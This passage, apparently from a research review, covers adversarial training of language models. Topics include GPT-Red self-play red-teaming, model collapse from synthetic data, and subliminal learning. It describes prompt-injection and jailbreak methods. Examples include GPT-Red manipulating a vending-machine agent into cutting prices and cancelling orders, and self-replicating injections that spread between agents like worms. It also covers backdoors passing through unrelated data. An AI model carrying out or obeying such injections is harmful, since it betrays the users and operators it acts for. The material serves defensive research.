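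*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation, in a simplified setting, of why training against attacks on a model's embeddings also limits the damage from attacks on its inputs. It analyses linear transformers, which are simpler relatives of the networks behind chat models, as they learn a task from examples in the prompt. The analysis adds a trainable embedding matrix, perturbs the embeddings during training, and derives an upper bound on the trained model's error when an attacker changes the original inputs. The bound gets smaller as the perturbations used in training get larger.

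The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which should be neither too large nor too small. As a rough illustration, if the matrix triples the length of every change, an attacker's change of length 1 becomes a shift of length 3, outside the range of a model trained on shifts of up to 2. If the matrix shrinks everything, inputs that need different answers end up close together, and the model has trouble telling them apart.

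This analysis usefully explains a mechanism, but it does not guarantee the same result for a chat model, which has many nonlinear parts that the analysis leaves out. In practice, embedding attacks also seem not to cover everything. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* describes MixAT, which adds some word-level attacks to the embedding attacks and does better with a similar running time. The same paper mentions a more encouraging result about suffixes, which are strings that an attacker appends to a request. Training on suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length, so fairly short attacks that take little compute may be enough for training.

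### Training the attacker and the defender together

Once a defender has learned to resist everything a fixed attacker produces, more training against that attacker teaches it nothing. In self-play, the attacker learns too. Both models usually train by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces a response, a program or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The defender isn't trained to predict the text of the attack, so the earlier argument that a model imitates whatever unmarked text it trains on doesn't apply, even though the prompt doesn't label the attack as one.

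*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compared self-play with training a defender alone against a static attacker. Self-play improved safety by a further 17.33%. The self-play attackers also produced much more varied prompts than attackers trained without a learning opponent, whose prompts fell into tight clusters.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich (2026) at Microsoft had more trouble keeping attacks varied. They trained the attacker alone first, then alternated updates between attacker and defender. The defenders reached competitive safety and kept their general usefulness, but the attacker's diversity tended to collapse under GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Evidently, an attacker that keeps learning doesn't always produce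 varied attacks. Perhaps it does so only when the defender closes each gap fast enough that repeating the same attack stops earning reward.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI made public in July 2026, uses self-play on a far larger scale. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, to attack other models, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

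To make the attacks realistic, each training environment comes with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may see and change. The environments are grouped into indirect injections, direct injections and jailbreaks. An indirect injection is hidden in material that the model reads during a task. A direct injection appears in the conversation itself and is meant to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's.

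| Environment | What the attacker controls | What earns the attacker a reward | What earns the defender a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | One tool result, or some unprotected files | The defender carries out the attacker's goal | Ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task |
| Direct injection | One lower-priority message | The defender breaks a higher-priority instruction | Keeping to that instruction |
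| Jailbreak | The user's side of a conversation | An answer close to the most harmful one possible | An answer far from it |

In the first group, a defender that refused every request would get no reward, because it would leave the user's task undone. But it could do well on the jailbreak reward by refusing everything, so other training tasks have to reward helpfulness.

A round of training on indirect injections goes as follows:

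1. The program picks an ordinary task from OpenAI's existing training material, a defender model, a place where hostile text could plausibly appear and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak (simulated) private data.
2. GPT-Red receives the user's latest message and usually the original content of the place it may alter. It drafts an attack and tries it on the defender through a special tool, which returns the defender's behaviour and often the probabilities of its tokens. It can revise and retry a limited number of times.
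3. GPT-Red submits a final attack. Automatic checks give it a reward of zero if it has broken the threat model, for instance by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The program inserts the attack, the defender carries on from that point, and both models learn from their rewards.

GPT-Red corresponds to the inner search for the worst case in the general objective from Mądry and colleagues, and the threat model corresponds to the set S of changes that the attacker may make. However, GPT-Red is not guaranteed to find the worst case, and how well prepared the defender is depends on how thorough the search is.

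Wallace and colleagues also had trouble getting varied attacks. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so they trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one demonstration with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker was probing each defender rather than repeating one universal attack.

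The cleanest evidence for self-play comes from a smaller experiment with direct injections. The researchers trained a small GPT-5 model against three attackers: a fixed model, a fixed model that could try out its attacks first, and a model that learned alongside the defender. Training against the third attacker produced the most robust defender, and did so fastest. Because the experiment deliberately varied the attacker, it is better evidence for the value of self-play than any comparison between successive GPT releases.

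The most quoted figure about GPT-Red measures its strength as an attacker. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the system found successful attacks in 84% of the scenarios from a 2025 competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Both attacked GPT-5.1, an older model that had never trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the comparison doesn't measure how well GPT-5.6 defends itself. Some of GPT-Red's lead also probably comes from being able to test its attacks. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans with a single attempt and did much better once it could run tests. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

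GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it also for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This is further evidence that GPT-Red is a strong attacker, and it explains why OpenAI keeps it separate from the models it releases.

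### What GPT-5.6 learned from it

GPT-Red trained by self-play against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI used it to write attacks for GPT-5.6 only after that training had ended. GPT-5.6's training therefore looks more like Rainbow Teaming with a much better generator and with rewards in place of written refusals. The paper describes the amount of attack data only as "a set of prompt injection attacks" among a wide range of other tasks, so outsiders cannot compare it with the 5–10% that Raza and colleagues recommend.

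OpenAI's headline result is that, on the company's hardest benchmark of direct injections, GPT-5.6 fails one-sixth as often as its best production model from four months earlier. That earlier model had probably also been trained on machine-generated attacks, because OpenAI had been using weaker predecessors of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. The sixfold drop is therefore progress from one generation to the next, and some of it may come from other differences between the two models.

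The remaining results differ in who wrote the attacks and whether the attacker could adapt to GPT-5.6.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Written by | Could adapt to GPT-5.6? | Resisted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections across many environments | GPT-Red | Yes | 99.95 |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | GPT-Red | Not stated | 95.9 |
| New indirect injections in the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red | Yes | over 96 |
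| Strong attacks, task sets and a whole domain kept out of training | Automated | No | over 50, up to 89 |
| Entries from the 2025 competition | People | No | 100 |

The first row gives the 0.05% failure rate that OpenAI reports for GPT-Red's direct injections. That rate is remarkably low, but GPT-Red also supplied the training data. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the attacks in the second row, so that row shows how much training can achieve against a known kind of attack.

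The fourth row shows the weakest results, partly by design. For one test, OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For other tests, it excluded entire sets of tasks and all agentic coding from training. Resistance rose in every case, so the model had learned something more general than the attacks it trained on, but it still failed on a sizeable share of the test attacks. Some apparent failures are grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model below 100%.

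Only the attackers in the last row were independent of OpenAI's own system. GPT-5.6 resisted all of the human attacks. The grader marked one as a success, but a person checked it and found that the grader was wrong. However, the contestants had written those attacks against earlier models. Replayed attacks are an easier test than a person who can study GPT-5.6 and try again, just as the stored grids were easier for Llama 2 than a fresh search.

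Repeated attempts also matter for the 0.05% figure. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. VentureBeat gives figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached almost 100%. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a model's failure rate can vary greatly between environments.

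OpenAI also checked that GPT-5.6 had not become robust merely by refusing more, and reports no loss of ordinary abilities. Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red has had less training so far on images, attacks spread over several conversation turns, and jailbreaks. The strong results for prompt injection should not be assumed to apply to those areas.

### Training against prompt injection in released products

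OpenAI was using a trained attacker to harden a product before GPT-Red. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated red-teaming for OpenAI's browser agent, which can view pages, click and type on a user's behalf. ITPro reports that this attacker was also trained by reinforcement learning and could find attacks that unfold over hundreds of steps. When the attacker finds a new technique, OpenAI adds it to the agent's training. This resembles the booster doses that Raza and colleagues propose, except that the new material comes from a machine searching for weaknesses rather than from falsehoods already in circulation.

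In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that this process had found self-replicating prompt injections. These get an agent to copy the hostile text into its own emails or files, where other agents may read it and copy it again, so that it spreads like a computer worm. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulations. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company found the attacks in June while training GPT-5.6 and has since made self-replication one of the goals it gives GPT-Red when training future models. OpenAI expects those models to be more robust but has not yet shown that they are. CBINEWS raises the possibility that the training could instead produce models that carry out such attacks more discreetly. A defender rewarded for resisting attacks has no obvious incentive to do that,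 though a flawed check for success might create one.

Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic as another developer that rewards models for resisting attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model matched or beat its predecessor on every prompt-injection test in the document. It also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. That result comes from an outside test, unlike OpenAI's figures for GPT-Red's own attacks. But a benchmark score doesn't show how much of the robustness came from training on attacks, let alone on machine-generated ones.

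Wallace and colleagues list a 2025 Google paper on defending Gemini against indirect prompt injections among earlier work that either prompted a model to generate attacks or trained an attacker on narrow goals in few environments.

Besides training its models, OpenAI runs automated monitors that look for and block injections, partly because it can update a monitor faster than it can retrain a model. Commentators quoted by Cross recommend that companies limit which agents may write emails or files, a restriction that works even when an attack on the model has succeeded.

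## The view that exposure to synthetic data does harm

Model immunisation and training on machine-generated attacks both depend on adding a right answer to the bad text, such as a correction or a refusal. Researchers who study model collapse train models on text from earlier models without adding such answers. In their experiments the text usually does harm, and repeating the process makes the harm worse. If the same applies to the "digital vaccines" that Xie and Hu suggest against collapse, a developer using them would be giving the model a small amount of the text that causes collapse, with nothing to counteract it.

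*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) makes the best-known case for this view. It distinguishes two stages of collapse. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and has often lost most of its variety.

### Three sources of error

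The main source of error is finite sampling. A developer trains on a limited number of texts, which by chance leave out some of the things the previous model could have written. This error would disappear with unlimited samples.

Limited model capacity is another source of error. If the data have two separate peaks and the developer fits a single bell curve, the curve will be highest somewhere between the peaks, where there may be hardly any data. More data won't fix this. If sampling and training were perfect, the error would occur only once, because a second bell curve fitted to samples from the first could match it exactly.

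Imperfect training adds errors even when the data are unlimited and the network is large enough. The training procedure may favour some solutions over others, or the loss may reward the wrong thing.

These errors can compound one another. A model that fits its sample too closely may give a high probability to text that people would rarely write, and the next model then trains on that text as if it were common. Shumailov and colleagues call extra capacity a double-edged sword because a more flexible model can either counteract sampling noise or learn it.

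### Why rare patterns vanish first

Suppose that a word makes up one in every thousand words of real text, and that a developer draws 1,000 words independently. The chance that the word is missing is

(1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A word ten times as common has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being missing from the sample. A model fitted to the sample's frequencies gives a missing word a probability of zero. It never writes the word, so later models trained on its output can't learn the word from it.

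If the word survives the first round, it faces the same risk in the next. When each model passes on 1,000 words, the chance that the word has disappeared is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. Its average share across many possible runs stays at one in a thousand, because it becomes more common in a few of them, but once it disappears from a run it can't return. Shumailov and colleagues show that in this idealised process a single word eventually has all the probability, and that our rare word has a one in a thousand chance of being that word. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) gives a similar result for a simple statistical model of next-word prediction, which always collapses when trained on synthetic data alone.

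A real network gives every token some probability, including tokens absent from its latest training set, and it keeps some of what it learned in pretraining. A missing word therefore becomes improbable instead of impossible, but the new data contain no information about how common the word ought to be.

The ends of a bell curve disappear in much the same way. Suppose a developer draws 100 values from a bell curve, computes their mean and their variance (the average squared distance from that mean), and uses these two numbers to define the next curve. The values in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the new variance is on average 0.99 of the old. After 100 rounds the average is

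0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

of the original variance. A few runs in which the curve happens to widen pull this average up, and in a typical run only about 13% is left.

Statisticians can remove the bias by dividing the sum of squares by 99 instead of 100. The average variance across runs then stays at its starting value, but the variance in a typical run still falls to about 36% of that value after 100 rounds. This happens because successive changes multiply, so a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original. Shumailov and colleagues use this corrected estimate in their theorem and prove that the variance goes to zero with probability one if the sample size stays fixed. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds that biased estimates speed up collapse, so the sample size has to grow faster each round to prevent it.

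More training on the synthetic text doesn't repair any of this. Information about the real data passes from a sample to a model and then to the model's output, and at each step some of it can be lost but none can be added. This is called the data-processing inequality. The missing word once made up a thousandth of real text, but no loss function or training schedule can recover that fact from the synthetic text. It has to come from elsewhere, such as fresh real data or someone who checks the output.

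A fact-checker's correction is outside information of this kind, so the argument counts only against a vaccine made entirely of unreliable samples, not against model immunisation. Such a vaccine might conceivably teach a model to recognise machine-made text, but it wouldn't supply the information that the text lacks.

### Chains of real language models

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the process on a language model, OPT-125m, which is very small by today's standards at 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles. For each 64-token block of the training set, the tuned model then generated the next 64 tokens, and its output became an equally large training set for the next generation.

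The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained on generated text, did worse on real articles but still learned part of the task. When they kept a random 10% of the real data in every round, the damage was minor.

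Later generations of the model produced more sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, but also a growing tail of sequences that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers suspected that repeated phrases were the cause and penalised repetition, but perplexity then doubled compared with the original.

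Some of the lost variety may come from how the text was generated. The researchers used beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it discards unusual wording even when the model has learned it. Xie and Hu point out that cautious generation settings in general remove rare material from the next training set. The experiment therefore tests the sampling argument less directly than it appears to.

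Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, varied the share of synthetic data in finer steps. He fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 2,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Each of the next seven generations also trained on 2,000 samples, of which a fixed share was written by the previous generation and the rest was fresh real text. A control chain trained only on real text stayed at a perplexity of 33.5.

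| Synthetic share of samples (%) | Extra perplexity after one round | Extra perplexity after seven rounds | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 34.4 |
| 50 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 35.9 |
| 75 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 38.6 |
| 100 | 15.5 | 93.5 | 126.9 |

Most of the damage came in the first round when the training data included some real text, but every round added damage when all of it was synthetic. In the fully synthetic chain, the share of two-word sequences that were distinct also fell from 0.68 to 0.38. The pattern was similar for Shakespeare, where perplexity ended at 37.6 when half the samples were synthetic and at 220.8 when all were. Wang also tried drawing the synthetic text from several models instead of one, which reduced the final damage by only about two points of perplexity in fully synthetic chains and made no detectable difference when half the text was synthetic.

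Wang ran each condition three times on one small model, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between the bottom row and the others. Each generation started from a fresh copy of GPT-2, so no model in the chain trained on synthetic text twice. The experiment therefore shows what repeated copying does to the text, but it doesn't test vaccination, meaning whether early exposure to such text helps a model cope with it later. Wang interprets the results using an epidemic model in which language models "recover" when developers retrain them on clean data and can then be infected again, but he assumed this recovery and reinfection and did not measure them.

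### Can one per cent of synthetic data cause collapse?

A widely repeated claim holds that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse. It comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, who proved it for linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. In their set-up, real answers follow one set of weights, w, and synthetic answers follow slightly different weights, w + δ. If a share p of the examples is synthetic, a model with plenty of data learns roughly w + pδ. This is the mixture result for unmarked text again, in a different setting. On real data the model's weights are off by pδ, and squaring that gives the second term of its error:

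test error ≈ σ² d/n + p² c²

Here σ² is the noise in the answers, d is the number of inputs, n is the number of examples, and c² is the average squared gap between synthetic and real answers. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error stops falling at p²c². The researchers call this plateau strong model collapse.

The plateau can be small, which is easy to miss in summaries of the result. If σ² and c² are 1 and d is 100, 1% synthetic data puts the plateau at 0.0001, and the model needs a million examples before the first term is that small. With 10%, the plateau is 0.01, and the first term reaches it at 10,000 examples. An unmarked injection of 5%, within the range that Raza and colleagues recommend for labelled claims, would give a plateau of 0.0025. "Collapse" is a strong word for an error of 0.0001, though whether any of these plateaus matters depends on how accurate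 the model has to be.

The result also assumes that the share of synthetic data stays fixed while the total grows without limit, and that the mismatch δ doesn't shrink as generators improve. A third assumption is that nothing in the inputs marks an example as synthetic, so the model can't learn separate rules for real and synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any training data whose distribution differs from that of the real data, so a badly chosen collection of human writing would count.

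The researchers tested the idea by training GPT-2 on a mix of simple children's stories and stories generated by another GPT-2. Even a moderate share of synthetic stories made the model improve more slowly as data was added. The researchers expect improvement to plateau eventually, but the experiment showed only the slowing. Their theory also predicts that synthetic data can harm larger models more, though extra size may help once a model has more parameters than training examples.

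The kind of synthetic text also seems to matter. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which covers a single round of training at a larger scale, contradicts some predictions of collapse for machine-written rephrasings but reports collapse-like patterns for textbook-style synthetic text.

### What counts as collapse

Whether these results show collapse depends on the definition. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 papers on the subject and finds eight definitions, some of which conflict. Some researchers count any rise in loss on real data as collapse. Others require the loss to grow without limit from generation to generation. Still others look for variety shrinking to nothing, rare cases disappearing, or output that no real source would produce.

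The same figures can then support opposite conclusions. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled over five generations and levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while another group cited it as evidence that collapse can be avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier version of the OPT-125m experiment, in which perplexity rose, fell back and settled between 12.5% and 50% above that of the first model. This counts as collapse if the definition requires only bizarre new text, but not if it requires the loss to grow without limit.

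Even the bell curve combines two effects, a wandering mean and a narrowing spread. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that only the wandering mean makes the curve's average distance from the original grow without limit. *Context Collapse* (2026) avoids confusing such effects by using only two precise definitions of collapse, unlimited growth in loss and vanishing variance. It is unclear whether Wang's half-synthetic chain meets the first definition. A slow, steady rise fitted the data better than a plateau, but seven rounds are too few to show whether the rise would continue indefinitely.

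Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many experiments discard all earlier data after each round, which developers do not do. They conclude that the most catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic conditions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) supports part of this conclusion with a theoretical analysis of models that train on one another's output. In that analysis, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing, provided that its sources receive information only from stable data.

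Still, Schaeffer and colleagues consider the threat to rare data real. I put more weight on that threat than on the dispute over terminology, because a model's average loss can look good while the model gets worse at unusual cases.

### Ordinary synthetic data and resistance to attack

A model could collapse without becoming easier to attack. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested resistance to attack separately. They started from Dolly, a set of about 15,000 everyday questions with answers written by people, and had models write new answers. One Llama 3.1 model answered every question in each single-source version, while four models of similar size from different developers split the questions in each multi-source version. The source models were small (about 7 to 10 billion parameters), medium (70 to 123 billion) or large (roughly 400 billion and up, where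 the developer has disclosed the size).

They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, on these datasets and on the human answers. To attack the fine-tuned models, they put 40 harmful requests into each of 28 known jailbreak templates, which made 1,120 prompts. A judge model scored every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table gives the share that scored 4 or 5.

| Who wrote the fine-tuning answers | Llama 8B, harmful responses (%) | Llama 70B, harmful responses (%) |
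|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 38.0 | 14.1 |
| People | 54.5 | 48.4 |
| One small model | 66.3 | 64.1 |
| Four small models | 59.4 | 39.6 |
| One medium model | not tested | 21.9 |
| Four medium models | not tested | 28.8 |
| One large model | not tested | 30.1 |
| Four large models | not tested | 50.8 |

Every kind of fine-tuning made the models easier to jailbreak. Using four source models instead of one reduced the damage when the sources were small, but increased it when they were medium or large. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models may each convey a fairly consistent safety policy, and that mixing several policies sends conflicting signals. This is plausible but hard to confirm from their design. The single source was always a Llama model, like the models they were training, so moving from one source to four also brought in other developers' styles and safety training. They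 acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of diversity from the effects of such differences.

Llama 8B's rate of harmful responses to jailbreaks rose from 38.0% to 66.3% even when the model was trained on its own answers to everyday questions.

Some summaries of the paper report a different figure, 36.3%, as if it were the failure rate of that model. Schaffelder and Gatt defined a "danger zone" of responses that scored at least 4 for both harmfulness and quality, since a fluent answer is more useful to an attacker than a garbled one. They then pooled these responses from all four versions of Llama 8B. The version trained on a single small model contributed 36.3% of the pool. That is one condition's share of the dangerous responses, and it would fall if another version got worse, even if this one stayed exactly the same. (The paper has a slip of its own here. Its text puts five of the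 six models trained on human or small-model answers above a 50% failure rate, but its figures put only four there.)

Human data also weakened the safeguards. Llama 8B failed on 1.3% of harmful requests without a jailbreak before fine-tuning and 47.2% after training on human answers, but at most 3.9% after training on the synthetic datasets. The human-trained model's harmful answers were often poor, and some were just repetitive lists, but machine authorship clearly isn't what breaks the safeguards. Kanaan and colleagues saw something similar when training on harmless, genuine notices made Llama obey more attacks, so fine-tuning on ordinary material seems able to erode a model's refusals whoever wrote it.

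The results also show why a measure of collapse can't replace a test of safety. After training on answers from four large models, Llama 70B predicted human text better, with perplexity down from 5.9 to 4.9, but its failure rate under jailbreaks rose from 14.1% to 50.8%.

These results all come from one model family, with a Llama model as the judge, and the questions in Dolly weren't designed to teach resistance to anything. The results are therefore weak evidence about training on attacks paired with refusals. But they mean that a developer who adds synthetic data for another purpose can't assume the model's existing defences will remain intact.

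### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Careful reading of the synthetic text would not catch every problem. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard any output that is not entirely numbers in the right format. A "student" that starts from the same base model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction, and afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), backdoors can also pass between models in this way.

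The original explanation, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise, depends on the shared starting point. In a simple version, the teacher differs from the base model by a small change in parameters, Δ_T. Its outputs on the number lists then differ from the base model's by about JΔ_T, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters change by Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is therefore

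Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student can't move away from the teacher and usually moves towards it, whatever the lists are about. The guarantee no longer holds for a student with different initial parameters, because its J is different.

In practice, the effect is much stronger when teacher and student share a base model, but it can occur when they don't. Tang and colleagues trained many pairs of small Pythia models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the target animal than any control, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both initial parameters and the order of their pretraining data, only 19% did, with a median increase of less than one point.

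Researchers disagree about how easily the effect occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains small added matrices. The rank of these matrices limits how many directions the update can take. In their tests, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Transfer also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student chose the wolf about 50% of the time under the system prompt it had trained with, but only 13% of the time with no system prompt, close to the 9% of an untrained model. They saw no transfer with Llama 3.1.

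When Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with the learning rate tuned separately for each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared and transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. A student of a cat-loving teacher named the cat 87% of the time with rank 1 and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning. Transfer also increased with penalties that keep the parameters close to their starting values and with more distinct training examples. These are all standard ways to prevent unwanted changes during fine-tuning, which makes the result awkward for developers. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning on a small model, so "artifact" seems too dismissive, though the sensitivity to prompts may well be real.

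A filter that screens text by its meaning has little to detect here. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number occurred. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models.

Subliminal learning is distinct from model collapse. As Xie and Hu point out, it can happen in a single round, the trait may be harmless, and the student need not get worse at anything. But it matters for how a developer makes the data to inject. If a model writes the corrections or refusals, and the student shares its base model, the student may learn more from them than the developer intended. Machine-written attacks pose less of this risk, as long as the student only receives them as input and isn't trained to predict their text.

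## The view that real data and selection protect, not exposure

Because a model's output can't restore what the model has lost, some researchers think whether synthetic data helps or harms a model depends on the outside information that comes with it. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) calls such information necessary to avoid collapse. It can come from real text kept in the training set, a program that checks the model's answers, or a person who rewrites the bad ones.

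If real data and selection protect the model, a developer gains nothing from the unreliable samples in a "digital vaccine" themselves. A simple test can distinguish a robust model from a well-chosen training set. After the developer finishes the model, someone else continues training it in the ordinary way on unfiltered machine-written text. A robust model would get worse more slowly than an ordinary one, but if the method only improved the training data, the two should get worse at about the same rate.

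### Adding to old data instead of replacing it

Most early experiments on collapse threw away the old data after each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with accumulation, where each model's output joins everything collected so far. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. Each model then wrote a new set of the same size for the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss on the original kind of story rose from round to round. When the stories accumulated, it stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so the "real" data was real only in the sense that it came from outside the chain.)

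Accumulation also gives later models more data to train on. As a control, the researchers let purely synthetic datasets grow at the same rate, and the loss still rose, though more slowly. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports a similar result for medical text. More synthetic data did not prevent the damage, but mixing in 25–75% real data reduced it. Without real data, perplexity on real clinical notes rose 39-fold by the fourth generation.

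Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression. If E₁ is the error of the first model, which trains only on real data, the error after n rounds is

replacement: E₁ × n

accumulation: E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Under replacement, each round adds new noise to the noise it inherits. If the data accumulate instead, round i supplies only 1/i of the training set, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error. After 20 rounds, the squared error has grown 20-fold under replacement and 1.6-fold under accumulation. With accumulation, the growth never exceeds a factor of π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow.

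This result is reassuring about runaway collapse, but it still allows the last model to be up to 64% worse than the first. In this setting, a developer would do better to ignore the synthetic data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same criticism of accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found that an image generator trained on accumulated pictures of faces still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses.

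Part of the benefit of keeping earlier data may depend on letting the training set grow every round, which also increases the compute needed for training. Drayson and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, limited how much data each model trained on. With that limit, training on text from several earlier generations harmed the models about as much as training on text from the latest generation alone.

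Accumulation doesn't make any model robust. In the TinyStories chains, every model started from fresh parameters, so all the protection was in the dataset.

### Ten real values in every hundred

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* lists regular additions of real data as another main remedy. Anchor data is real, human-written data that a developer keeps in every round of training. In the bell curve example, even a small amount of it can help a lot.

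In the original chain, with 100 values a round, the average variance shrinks by 1% each time. Now suppose that ten of the 100 values come from the real distribution, whose variance is 1, and 90 come from the previous curve, whose variance is V. Ignoring drift of the mean, the next curve has an average variance of

V′ = 0.99 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × V)

V′ equals V at 0.099/0.109, or about 0.91, so the average variance settles near 91% of its true value instead of falling to zero. Even a curve that has already collapsed would recover, because the gap to 0.91 halves about every six rounds. With only one real value in every hundred, the average variance would still settle near 0.50.

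Drift in the mean would raise the 91% to about 95%, because the real values would lie slightly to one side of the synthetic ones and add to the spread. A single chain also fluctuates around the average, typically by about 0.3.

The ten real values have to be new each time. If the developer reuses the same ten, the curve settles around their spread, and a variance computed from ten values is typically off by about 40%. A large text corpus is a much better anchor than ten numbers, but reusing the corpus won't add a rare fact that it lacks.

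If the developer stops adding real values, the variance shrinks by 1% a round, as it did before. Many rounds of exposure to synthetic values have not made the curve any more resistant to them.

### Can ordinary training cope with unmarked synthetic data?

Two theoretical papers from 2026 analyze what happens when a developer trains on a mix of real and synthetic data without distinguishing between them. They seem to reach opposite conclusions.

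Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analyse a model that learns the next word after a fixed context by counting. In each round, a share r of its sample is fresh real text and the rest comes from the previous model. Its expected squared error R follows

Rₜ = (n₀/nₜ) R₀ + (1 − 1/nₜ)(1 − r)² Rₜ₋₁

where nₜ is the sample size in round t. The first term is new sampling noise. The second is inherited error, which shrinks because only a share 1 − r of the text carries it forward. If r stays above some fixed minimum and the samples keep growing, both terms go to zero, and the model recovers the true distribution. The real share can even decline towards zero, provided that it does so slowly and the samples grow fast enough. A share that falls as 1/t with samples that grow as t² would work.

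This does not contradict the permanent error that Dohmatob and colleagues derived for linear regression, because in their set-up the synthetic answers always stay the same distance from the truth. Here the synthetic text comes from the previous model, so it improves when the model does.

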